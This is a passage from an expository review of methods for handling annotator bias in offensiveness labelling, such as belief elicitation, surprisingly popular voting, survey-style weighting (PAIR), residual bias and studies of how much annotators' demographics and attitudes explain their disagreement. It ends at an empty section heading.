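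Developers can put the same question to a language model. Weerasooriya and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a member of one party and say how offensive a comment would be to another. Its predictions agreed more with the majority vote of nine automatic filters than with the human annotators. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) uses a more careful prompt. The model first estimates what fraction of "a broad, diverse pool" would find a post offensive. It then decides whether one annotator's group would find the post more offensive than the pool would, less offensive, or about the same. The prompt includes an instruction never to infer an opinion from an identity. But training rewards only a correct final offensive-or-not label, not an accurate estimate of the pool. The estimate may therefore help the model predict labels without reliably measuring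 what people think.

### When the majority is wrong about a fact

Another method uses predictions to find the correct answer when the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Say 60% answer yes, and they expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40% know the right answer but realise the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to answer yes. The average prediction is 86% for yes and 14% for no. Since 40% actually answer no, far more than predicted, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer and wins. According to MIT, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote on questions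 about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

The method depends on people who know the truth also knowing that others don't. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes the mathematical guarantee that, with a large enough crowd, the rule finds the correct answer even if the crowd does worse than random guessing. The paper extends the rule to rankings, which annotators also produce when they compare chatbot answers. The obvious extension would need a predicted probability for every possible order, and four answers already have 24, so the researchers ask for simpler predictions. If a team can collect more detail in only one of the two, people's votes or their predictions, the researchers suggest the predictions may be the better choice.

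All of this depends on the question having a correct answer. If 25% of annotators find "Whatever you say, boss" offensive and everyone expected only 10% to, the surprisingly popular answer is "offensive". A similar result would be useful if the question were whether the writer was being sarcastic, because the minority may have noticed something the majority missed. If the question is whether the site's users would take offence, the result shows that annotators underestimate how many of their colleagues do, but the team can't learn from it what the users think. Prelec and colleagues think the method can be used more widely, including for panel decisions about artistic merit. But Pandita and colleagues argue that Bayesian truth serum, an older method of Prelec's that also pairs answers with predictions, suits social media posts less well because several answers can be valid.

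### Whether the question can reach traits nobody has named

Jakobsen and colleagues' claim that belief elicitation can't reduce biases from unknown traits seems too strong. They ask annotators to predict the average answer of a group that is half Democrats and half Republicans, but that group also includes old and young people, strict and lenient people, and heavy and light internet users. To predict the group's average, an annotator should set aside anything unusual about their own view, whatever the reason for it.

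Ben sees a jab at someone's bossiness as ordinary banter, but he may well know that other people are touchier. If someone asks him how the site's users would react to the "boss" comment, he can correct for his tolerance even if the team has never thought of tolerance as a trait. Carla can't do the same, because she doesn't hear the sarcasm and has no reason to think that anyone else would. So the method may correct for a trait the team doesn't know about, provided that annotators realise it sets them apart. Political party is a favourable test case because Americans constantly hear how the parties differ.

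Psychologists have found that people usually base their predictions of other people's answers partly on their own, which is called the false consensus effect. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that this can be rational, because your own opinion is a sample of one from the population. In a simple model, each prediction would be a weighted average of the annotator's own answer, with weight *w*, and an estimate of public opinion that all annotators share. The gap between two groups' predictions would then be *w* times the gap between their own answers. The party gaps in the first experiment imply a *w* of about 0.13 for one kind of argument and 0.07 for the other. For a trait like Carla's, *w* could be close to 1, and asking about other people would then remove almost none of the gap.

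A question about how "people in general" would answer would avoid naming any trait, but Jakobsen and colleagues did not test one. The closest precedent is *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), in which annotators labelling photographs considered how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond. That question names no trait either, but crowdworkers are the wrong population for most purposes. If they tolerate insults better than the public does, even a perfect prediction of their answers reproduces the bias. "People in general", by contrast, is so vague that one annotator may picture neighbours while another pictures strangers online.

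An experiment could settle much of this. One team would write the questions without knowing which traits were under study. A separate team would measure several traits after the labelling, such as tolerance of insults, experience as a forum moderator and skill at detecting sarcasm. Each annotator would give their own judgement, then be randomly assigned to predict the average answer of either a half-Democrat, half-Republican group or 100 adults drawn at random from the country. A proper national survey of the same items would supply the true averages. The items should not be chosen for a known bias, and their true averages should range from near 0 to near 1, so that predictions that drift towards the middle aren't mistaken for accurate ones.

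The main result for each hidden trait would be its gap in beliefs divided by its gap in judgements. If individual judgements have a standard deviation of 0.35, detecting a gap of 0.10 on one item takes about 190 people on each side of the trait, and comparing two gaps takes more. Ratios near 0.1 for the national question would show that belief elicitation can reduce biases the question writers never thought of. Ratios near 1 would support Jakobsen and colleagues. A mixture seems most likely, with low ratios for tolerance of insults and high ones for missing sarcasm. The researchers would also have to compare the beliefs with the national survey, because beliefs on both sides of a trait could again converge on the wrong number.

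No such experiment seems to have appeared. In April 2026, RePEc's *Robert Böhm* page, part of an index of economics research, still listed the original study as a working paper. In the meantime, a team whose two batches of annotators differ for unknown reasons, such as the batches that marked 20% and 30% of the same comments offensive, could try a cheap version. It could ask both batches to predict how a random sample of the site's users would answer, and survey some actual users on a few hundred of the comments. If both batches' predictions move close to the users' answers, then asking for predictions has reduced the bias, even though the team still doesn't know its source.

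## Weighting labels to match a population

Unlike belief elicitation, which changes the question that annotators answer, weighting adjusts the finished labels. It counts some labels more heavily than others so that the makeup of the weighted annotator pool matches the target population's. Survey researchers have done this for decades, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, urge AI developers to borrow the technique. They give the example of surveys that get more answers from women than from men, where statisticians count each woman's answer as slightly less than one and each man's as slightly more.

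### From shares to weights

The simplest version is post-stratification. The team sorts its annotators into groups by a recorded trait and gives every label from a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the target population ÷ group's share of the annotator pool

*Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to machine learning with a method called PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication). In its example, half the population is type A, who are less likely to call a tweet offensive, and half is type B, who are more likely to. The pool is two-thirds A and one-third B, so an A label gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 and a B label gets 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5. Dividing both weights by the smaller one gives 1 and 2, so the team can apply them by putting each A label into the training data once and each B label twice.

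Suppose six A annotators and three B annotators label "Whatever you say, boss," and one of the As and all three Bs mark it offensive. Four of the nine labels, or 44%, are "offensive", so the majority label is "not offensive". After the team duplicates the B labels, seven of the 12 labels, or 58%, are "offensive", and the majority label becomes "offensive".

Weights aren't always whole numbers. If they were 1 and 1.4, the team could multiply each label's loss by its weight during training instead of copying labels.

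Giving a label more weight is like copying it, which adds no new information. To find how many equally weighted labels would be as informative as a weighted set, survey statisticians divide the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. For six labels with weight 1 and three with weight 2, this gives 144 ÷ 18 = 8, so the nine labels are about as informative as eight equally weighted ones. The loss is much larger if a group makes up 20% of the population and only 2% of the pool. Its labels get a weight of 10, and 100 labels become about as informative as 38, because two of them carry a fifth of the total weight.

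The team also needs a source for the population shares, and official sources differ. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared a million synthetic Korean profiles with official statistics on sex, age and province. The largest difference in any subgroup's share was 1.81 percentage points when compared with the April 2026 resident register, which includes citizens living abroad, but 0.56 points when compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Most labelling teams have a bigger problem, because no census covers a website's users or their tolerance of insults.

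### A simulation with one cause of bias

To test PAIR, Eckman, Ma and colleagues needed a population whose views they knew, so they simulated one. They started with 3,000 real tweets and 12 existing labels for each, covering both offensive language and hate speech. If a share *p* of the 12 annotators had called a tweet offensive, a simulated A annotator would do so with probability *p* − β and a simulated B annotator with probability *p* + β, both kept between 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.30 and built four training sets for each value. The last column of the table gives the average error that follows from each mix of A and B annotators when β is 0.30, excluding tweets whose probabilities hit 0 or 1.

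| Training set | A labels per tweet | B labels per tweet | Average error when β = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | −0.10 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | −0.15 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 0 |

They trained RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text, on each set and measured calibration, here the average gap between the model's probability for a tweet and the share of "offensive" labels in the balanced set. For offensive language, this gap grew with β when the model was trained on either unbalanced set. With PAIR, the gap didn't grow and stayed close to the gap for the balanced set.

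The models' yes-or-no decisions barely differed in F1, a score that combines the share of offensive tweets a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. The table suggests why. If labels are 0.10 too low, the majority label changes only for tweets that between 50% and 60% of the population would call offensive. A team that checks only its filter's decisions could therefore miss the bias, but the filter's probabilities would still be skewed for anyone who uses them, for instance to decide which comments a moderator should see first.

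Results for hate speech were unstable. The original annotators had marked it less often, with a median of 17% per tweet compared with 67% for offensive language, so the probability for many tweets hit the lower limit of 0. If 10% of people call a tweet hateful and β is 0.30, an A annotator's probability stops at 0 while a B annotator's rises to 0.40, and the population's rate doubles to 20%. When the researchers kept only tweets with a *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, PAIR improved calibration for hate speech too. But this left 360 tweets, the F1 scores had no clear pattern, and PAIR's score fell unexpectedly at the largest β. The researchers also generated each training set only once, so chance may explain some of this.

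Group membership was the only cause of bias in the simulation, so the three B labels were a fair sample of the labels the missing B annotators would have given. The experiment is good evidence that a correction made by copying labels carries through to the trained model's probabilities, but it couldn't test whether a real team would pick the right groups.

### What remains when a trait is unrecorded

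Suppose a team weights its labels by group, but a hidden trait also affects them. In one group, people without the trait mark a comment offensive at a rate *r*, and people with it at a rate *r* + *d*, so *d* is the trait's effect. If a share *h* of the group's annotators have the trait, their average is *r* + *dh*. If a share *k* of the same group in the population have it, the population's average is *r* + *dk*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *d*(*h* − *k*). Post-stratification multiplies each group's average by the group's true share of the population, *s*, so the error in the final estimate is

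residual bias = Σ *s* × *d* × (*h* − *k*), summed over the groups.

For example, the hidden trait might be spending hours a day on social media. If 70% of annotators in every group do this, compared with 40% of the population, and the habit raises the chance of an "offensive" label by 0.20, the residual bias is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. At a rate near 50%, increasing the number of labels from ten to 10,000 reduces the typical random error from about 0.16 to 0.005, but the bias stays at 0.06.

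The residual bias is zero if the trait has no effect, or if it is equally common among annotators and the public within each group. It can also be zero by chance, if errors in different groups cancel.

Weighting by a recorded trait removes part of the error if that trait is related to the hidden one. In the earlier example, crowdworkers are more tolerant of insults than the public by 20 points in each party. If the pool is 80% Republican, it marks 27.2% of comments offensive, while an evenly split public would mark 40%. Weighting by party raises the pool's figure to 32%, which removes 4.8 of the 12.8 missing points. The remaining 8 points are the residual bias, which equals the 20 points of excess tolerance times an effect of 0.40.

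Weighting does about as badly on real surveys. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) tested a range of weighting procedures on online surveys of people who had volunteered, comparing the results with 24 benchmarks. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and no procedure brought it below 6, so even the best one removed only about 30% of the bias.

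Sometimes a team has recorded a trait for its annotators but can't find out how common it is in the population. The team then knows *h* and can estimate *d* from its own labels if it assumes that the trait has the same effect on the public, so only *k* is unknown. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) develops a method for this situation, in which researchers try different values for the population and see how much the estimate changes. Asking annotators about a trait is therefore useful even when no census covers it.

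### When weighting makes the error larger

Suppose type A people in the population mark 40% of comments offensive and type B people mark 60%. The two types are equally common, so the true rate is 50%. The annotators are stricter than the people they represent, with type A annotators marking 50% and type B annotators 80%. In a pool that is two-thirds type A, the unweighted rate is 60%. Weighting the two types equally raises it to 65%, further from the true rate.

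The unweighted labels contained two errors that partly cancelled. Annotators of both types were too strict, which added 15 points, but the pool had too few of the stricter type, which subtracted five. Weighting removed only the second error, so the total error rose from 10 points to 15. In general, weighting makes an estimate worse when the error from the pool's makeup has the opposite sign to the residual bias and is less than twice its size.

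This could easily happen with annotators. The few people over 70 who label data online are probably unusual for their age, and a large weight multiplies the effect of whatever is unusual about them. Pew Research Center cites two studies of online volunteer surveys in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only minimally and sometimes increased it. A team can't tell from its labels whether weighting reduced the bias, because the weighted figure of 65% looks just as plausible as the unweighted 60%. To find out, it would have to survey some members of the population on a sample of the comments.

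Weights can also harm the people a model makes decisions about. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studied weights meant to even out a model's predictions between groups in the data, rather than between groups of annotators. The weights raised the rate of positive predictions for groups in which the predicted event was rarer and lowered it for groups in which it was more common. The harm was greatest in small groups where the event was more common. Eckman, Ma and colleagues didn't examine how PAIR affects fairness between subgroups, so a team that uses it should check this separately.

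### Which traits are worth weighting on

A trait biases the labels only if it affects both who becomes an annotator and how they label. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes. This person may be more willing than most to label photographs of possible bike-lane violations, and also more likely to see a violation in them. The labels would not be biased if the pool had too many cyclists but they labeled like everyone else. They would also not be biased if cyclists labeled differently but were no more willing to take part, because the pool would then have the right share of cyclists and their weight would be 1.

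A weighting variable therefore has to be related to the labels. Weighting a pool by handedness would make the weights uneven, and so the estimate noisier, without removing any bias, unless handedness were related to the labels. Age and gender are popular mainly because census offices publish them. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias.

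Pew Research Center concluded that choosing the right variables matters more than choosing the right statistical method. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a reply on a statistics blog, mostly agrees but defends complex methods because they let statisticians adjust for more variables. One such method, multilevel regression and post-stratification, estimates each small group's answers partly from those of similar groups, so it can handle more groups than simple weights can. Both points seem right, but neither approach helps with a trait that nobody recorded.

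Eckman, Plank and Kreuter also suggest recruiting a more varied pool of annotators as an alternative to weighting, though they note that many people have no interest in labelling data. Projects that don't aim to represent a population's own views can also use training, feedback and better examples to make annotators label more alike.

### Groups with no annotators

If a group is missing from the pool, its pool share is zero, so the formula for its weight divides by zero. In practice, the group has no labels to weight. Suppose people over 70 make up 15% of a site's users and none of the annotators, and 40% of the other users would mark a comment offensive. The true rate across all users could be anywhere from 34%, if none of the over-70s would mark it offensive, to 49%, if all of them would. No weighting of the existing labels can narrow that range.

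Empty groups become common once a team combines several traits. Song and Hong used two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces, or 204 combinations. With a million profiles, they had no empty combinations, but a pool of 60 annotators would leave at least 144 empty. Raking, a common way around this, adjusts the weights until the totals for sex, age and province each match the population, so the team needs some annotators over 70 but not a woman over 70 in every province. Teams can also merge groups, for example by letting people in their 60s stand in for older people. With either method, the team assumes that people in the empty groups would label like the annotators it has.

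*Theory and practice in non-probability surveys* (Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) uses causal inference to work out when a survey of volunteers can avoid selection bias. Mercer's slides for a 2017 talk at the National Institute of Statistical Sciences list three conditions. First, researchers must have measured every trait that is related to both taking part and the answers. Second, the sample must not systematically leave out any kind of person whose answers are distinctive. Third, the sample must have the right mix of the measured traits, which is the condition weighting can fix.

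The records may not show what kind of person is missing. A pool could have plenty of annotators in every age group, party and region, but nobody who has been the target of a harassment campaign. The team would notice an empty age group, but it would get no warning of this gap because the weights would look normal.

### Why a bigger pool doesn't solve the problem

A team might hope that enough annotators would make up for an unrepresentative pool. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact identity for how far a sample's average is from the population's:

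sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. If people who find a comment offensive are slightly more likely to become annotators, ρ is slightly above zero. In a random sample from a large population, ρ is almost exactly zero.

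A site might recruit 1,000 of its million users to label a comment that 40% of all its users find offensive. If their party mix is already right, all the weights are 1, but a hidden trait could still make their average 0.06 too high. The square root is then 31.6 and σ is 0.49, so ρ is only about 0.004. Yet the 1,000 labels are about as accurate as labels from 67 users chosen at random. Meng found a correlation of similar size, about −0.005, for reporting a plan to vote for Donald Trump in a large survey of the 2016 US election. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

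In the version for weighted averages, ρ becomes the correlation between a person's answer and their weight, with a weight of zero for everyone outside the sample. The square root becomes √((1 − *f* + *CV*²)/*f*), where *CV* is the weights' standard deviation divided by their mean. Uneven weights make this factor larger, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation by enough to compensate. PAIR's weights of 0.75 and 1.5 increase the factor by about 6%, and weighting on a useful trait should easily lower the correlation by enough to offset that.

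Nobody can work out ρ from the sample alone, since it depends on how the people in the sample differ from those outside it. Meng could calculate it for Trump voters because the true result was known after the election. A labelling team would need comparable information, such as a survey of its users.

The identity also assumes that the sample comes from the population. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that 22% of the workers who labelled data for InstructGPT were Filipino and 22% were Bangladeshi. If a developer wants to represent American users, most of those workers aren't in the target population, and the identity doesn't cover the error from using them in place of Americans.

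The American vaccination campaign of 2021 allowed a rare test of survey weighting, because official records showed how many people had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with those records. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week and weighted their answers by age and gender, among other things. In April its weekly estimates were no more accurate than those from a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round also weighted by education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high in May.

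The most accurate survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 respondents per round and was off by about four points in mid-May. It had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and given tablets to people without internet access. Its weights also varied the least, which suggests to Bradley and colleagues that its accuracy came more from careful recruitment than from later adjustment. Labelling differs somewhat from polling because a model learns from patterns across many comments and doesn't need an exact percentage for each one. But if a pool of annotators is generally too lenient about sarcasm, the model will learn that leniency from thousands of comments.

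### Using groups to estimate annotators' errors

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues used recorded traits differently in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021), which came before PAIR. In a set of Wikipedia comments, they found that native English speakers marked 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers 11.8%. They treated such gaps as errors and built GroupAnno, a statistical model that estimates the errors and tries to recover each comment's true label.

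GroupAnno estimates how often each annotator recognises a toxic comment and how often they recognise a harmless one. Each rate starts from an overall average, with an adjustment for each group the annotator belongs to and another for the individual. The algorithm uses the annotators' vote shares as initial estimates of the true labels, estimates everyone's rates from those labels, uses the rates to improve the label estimates, and repeats. The group adjustments are most useful for annotators who have labelled only a few items, because those items are too few to estimate their individual rates well.

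In one simulated dataset, GroupAnno recovered 92.5% of the true labels, compared with 71.6% for majority vote. A similar model that estimated individual annotators' rates without using groups recovered 91.1%.

GroupAnno works without population shares but requires every item to have a single true label. If type B people find a comment offensive and type A people don't, GroupAnno has to treat one group as mistaken, whereas post-stratification counts both views in proportion to the population. Later, *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* kept the single true label and added a fairness requirement to the merging of labels, while PAIR replaced the true label with a population's judgement. Both GroupAnno and PAIR depend on records of the right annotator traits, but in Liu and colleagues' simulation, knowing the groups added only 1.4 percentage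 points to what a model could learn from the annotators' individual records.

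## How much of the disagreement recorded traits explain

Projects that record annotators' traits usually record age, gender, race, education and perhaps politics. Studies of real labels mostly support the finding from Liu and colleagues' simulation that grouping annotators by such traits adds little to a model that already uses each annotator's individual record. Several also find that attitudes matter more than demographics. These results don't show that a team can ignore the demographic makeup of its pool.

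### Dividing up the variation

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in labels is associated with annotators' recorded traits. They used ten datasets that kept each annotator's label separately, on subjects such as toxicity, politeness and irony. For each dataset, they fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each text, since some comments are ruder than others, and an effect for each trait. R² is the share of the variance in the labels that the regression accounts for.

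Annotators' recorded traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in their labels. A similar regression on a survey of American voters explained 72% of the variance in their choice for president in 2012.

These percentages slightly understate how much of the disagreement traits explain. If two annotators agree that one comment is vile and another is harmless, their labels vary but they don't disagree. The last column of the table therefore leaves out the variance between texts and gives the traits' approximate share of the remaining variance.

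| Labels | Recorded traits | Explained by traits | Explained by the text | Unexplained | Traits' share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, comments from three sites | Demographics, attitudes, media habits | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
| Irony | Demographics | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% | 11% |
| Toxicity, tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
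| Sentiment | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% | 5% |
| Offensiveness, Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4% |
| Social acceptability, volunteer annotators | Demographics | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% | 1% |

Even by this measure, traits account for no more than about 15% of the disagreement in any of the ten datasets. The regression only adds up the effects of individual traits, so it leaves out any effect that depends on a combination, such as being both old and conservative.

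Hu and Collier suggest that some of the unexplained variance comes from traits the datasets didn't record, such as personality, moral beliefs and life experience. But the unexplained variance also includes mistakes and reactions specific to one person and one text. Annotators often contradict themselves when they label the same item twice, so the unexplained share is an upper limit on how much more unrecorded traits could explain.

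### A group's average and a person's labels

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but this may not be true of many of them.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group membership helps predict individual annotators' labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 annotators from Kumar and colleagues' 2021 collection of social media comments. Their baseline model learned each annotator's habits from that person's labels. They then added a component that everyone in the same group shared, with groups defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators among the groups at random.

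For labels by women, the average F1 was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group. It was hard for group information to improve the predictions in this test, because the model could already learn from each annotator's own labels, about 22 per person across training and testing. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that group traits can still serve as a base rate, which is a reasonable first guess about someone with no labeling record.

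*Beyond Demographics* tested whether knowing annotators' recorded traits helps a model predict their labels. It used 147,297 labels that 2,614 American annotators had given to 21,632 texts in five existing datasets, on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, to predict which label a particular annotator gave a text. One version was given only the text. Other versions were also given the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number, or both. The researchers trained each version 30 times to detect small differences.

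On new texts labeled by annotators in the training data, traits improved the model's predictions on all five tasks. Annotator IDs improved predictions much more, because they let the model link labels from the same person. Adding traits to the IDs made no substantial difference.

The researchers also trained the model on about 70% of the annotators in each dataset and tested it on annotators it had never seen. Neither traits nor IDs helped noticeably in this test. An ID can't help with a new annotator, but traits should have helped if the model had learned, for example, how older women tend to rate politeness.

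To find out why traits had helped with familiar annotators, the researchers compared people with common and rare combinations of traits. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, while only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education or less. Traits improved predictions most for annotators with a unique combination, and did not consistently improve them for those with the most common combinations. Because the Pacific Islander man's traits identified him as an ID number would, the model could learn his habits from his other labels without learning anything about Pacific Islanders.

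The researchers also mention the possibility that people with rare combinations of traits may have had experiences that affect their judgement more. Even if this is true, it wouldn't help a team much, because a model can't learn a group's pattern from one member.

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' comments to predict individual ratings from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). With the text alone, its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding demographics reduced the error to 0.79, as did adding a short survey about annotators' media use and their opinions of online content. Adding both reduced it to 0.69. Adding annotators' ID numbers instead raised the error slightly, from 0.88 to 0.92.

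A footnote in the same paper offers a way the two studies might be reconciled. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers to the demographic and survey questions belonged to more than one annotator, so a full description nearly always identified one person. If the model had seen other labels from that person, it could have used the description as an identifier. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model made poor use of ID numbers because language models handle words better than arbitrary codes. Their result therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from identifying individual annotators and how much from general links between people's labels and their media use and opinions.

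### Asking a language model to answer as someone else

Some researchers skip the training and use sociodemographic prompting, which means describing a person to a language model and asking it to label a text as that person would. If it worked, it would be a cheap way to add the views of groups missing from the annotator pool.

Describing the annotator to the model helped little in early tests. Hu and Collier tried it on four datasets with six models from 2023, including GPT-4. On the irony labels, where traits explained 9% of the variance, the models' predictions explained one percentage point more of the variance on average when the description was included. On the two sets of toxicity labels, the description made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse. It helped most on texts where many annotators disagreed by a small amount, such as those with ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3.

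The models did much better on opinion surveys. Hu and Collier asked them to predict 600 Americans' answers to 21 questions from the 2012 election survey. One of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that a regression on the same traits could explain. But when traits explained less than 10% of the variance, as in most labelling datasets, the models often captured almost none of it.

*Beyond Demographics* found that giving descriptions of the annotators to a Llama 3 model that had not been fine-tuned had effects that varied by task. The smaller version's clearest gain was about three F1 points on politeness. On most other tasks, the descriptions made no difference or slightly lowered its score.

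All of these models are old, and newer ones may better predict which remarks would bother which kinds of people. But no model can work out from someone's age and gender what those traits don't determine. Women who are 70 label comments in many different ways, and a model that convincingly imitates a 70-year-old woman reproduces only one of them.

### Giving each annotator a personal baseline

One of the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues reanalysed was POPQUORN, the Reddit comments for which demographic differences in ratings were no longer clear once each annotator had a personal baseline for strictness. In an appendix, they repeated the original analysis with and without these baselines, and the results suggest that the differences may be real but are estimated less precisely when the baselines are included. Without baselines, annotators aged 25 to 29 rated comments 0.30 points lower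 than the comparison age group, with a standard error of 0.045. With baselines, the estimate was still 0.30 points lower, but the standard error was 0.159. A 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.61 points lower to 0.01 points higher, so the data are consistent with a large difference between the age groups and, just barely, with none.

The uncertainty grew because POPQUORN's 13,036 ratings come from only 262 people, about 50 each. A regression without personal baselines counts 50 ratings from one strict 27-year-old as 50 separate pieces of evidence about people in their late twenties, while one with baselines counts them mostly as evidence about that person. A team that wants to measure the effect of age therefore needs more annotators, because more labels from the same people won't help much.

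The Measuring Hate Speech corpus had more annotators (1,385 after data cleaning), but again no trait had a clear effect on its own. The effect of age depended on political ideology. Among the most conservative annotators, older people gave lower hate speech ratings than younger people, while among the most liberal, older people gave higher ones.

A combination can pass a statistical test without being a real bias. In the same corpus, Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to texts with a lot of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. Maurer and colleagues read the texts and found that Hindu annotators had happened to receive more of them and had tended to rate those particular texts as not hateful. Correcting for this supposed effect of religion would have added an error to the labels.

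### Attitudes, values and knowledge

Traits had clear effects of their own in the other two datasets, but these traits were attitudes and values rather than demographics. One was Kumar and colleagues' collection, which Maurer and colleagues analysed in three separate samples. The only two annotator characteristics with clear effects in all three samples were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought the site should remove it.

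Unsurprisingly, someone who wants a comment removed also rates it as toxic. Both answers are about the comment itself, so the removal answer is almost a second label. A team can't use it to recruit a balanced pool, because annotators can only give it after reading the comment.

The remaining dataset has a more useful measure. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of 40 English comments each. Participants then answered a 36-statement questionnaire measuring six moral values, including care, loyalty and purity. One statement about care was "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard".

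Davani and colleagues found substantial differences between annotators from different regions of the world and concluded that individuals' moral values shape these differences. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the same annotators into two halves and analysed each separately. Care was the only trait that had a clear effect on its own in both halves. About half of the effects they found, including those of combinations of traits and wording, appeared in both. The halves had rated the same comments under the same instructions and had similar demographics, so a team should be cautious about any effect seen in only one pool.

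Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, compared attitudes with demographics more directly. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, then measured seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, empathy and support for free speech. For the five anti-Black posts, scores for racist beliefs correlated at −0.51 with ratings of offensiveness. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance associated with the trait, which is 26%. Belief in the harm of hate speech accounted for 20% and conservative politics for 14%. Converted to the same measure, gender accounted for about 2.5% and race for about 1%.

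The gap between attitudes and demographics is large, but these percentages are higher than Hu and Collier's partly because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over five posts. Averaging cancels many random errors, so a trait explains more of the remaining variation. The racist-beliefs scale also overlaps with the task. It measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists. One of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to find it offensive.

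A second study was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with six annotators for each of 571 posts. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and conservatives, as mentioned earlier, rated posts in African American English as more offensive. In the first study, Black and white annotators had not differed measurably in how offensive they found such posts, although the researchers had expected them to. Balancing the annotator pool only by race would therefore have given a team no protection against the political difference.

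Sap and colleagues then tested whether the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, reflected these attitudes. On anti-Black posts, the filter's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it only suggests that the filter's scores reflect the high scorers' views more than the low scorers'.

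Attitudes may matter less when a text answers the question clearly. *Whose truth is it anyway?* reports two experiments in which about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States were asked what position a sentence attributed to a political party. Some sentences stated the position clearly, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", while others left it open, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders".

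People almost always agreed on the clear sentences. Overall, the distance between their ideology and the party's had practically no effect on their accuracy. Its effect on the ambiguous sentences was inconsistent. In the Netherlands, when the researchers counted only "no stance" as correct, people furthest from the party were right about 10 percentage points more often than those closest to it. In the United States, when the researchers also accepted reasonable guesses about the party's position, people further from the party were right about 5 points less often.

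The researchers also found that political knowledge affected how people read the ambiguous sentences, since people who know a party's platform can fill in what the sentence leaves out. The direction of the effect again depended on the country. More knowledgeable people were more likely to match the researchers' answers in the Netherlands but less likely to in the United States. Replacing the party's name with "X" reduced the share of people who read a position into an ambiguous sentence only from 85% to 80%.

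These findings are a good reason to ask annotators a few questions about their attitudes to the task, as Sap and colleagues recommend. The questions can be short, and some annotators may mind them less than questions about their religion or sexuality. In Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's experiment, the survey about online life improved predictions as much as demographics did. But to use the answers for weighting, a team would need to run its own survey of the population.

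### Why a weak trait can still bias a pool

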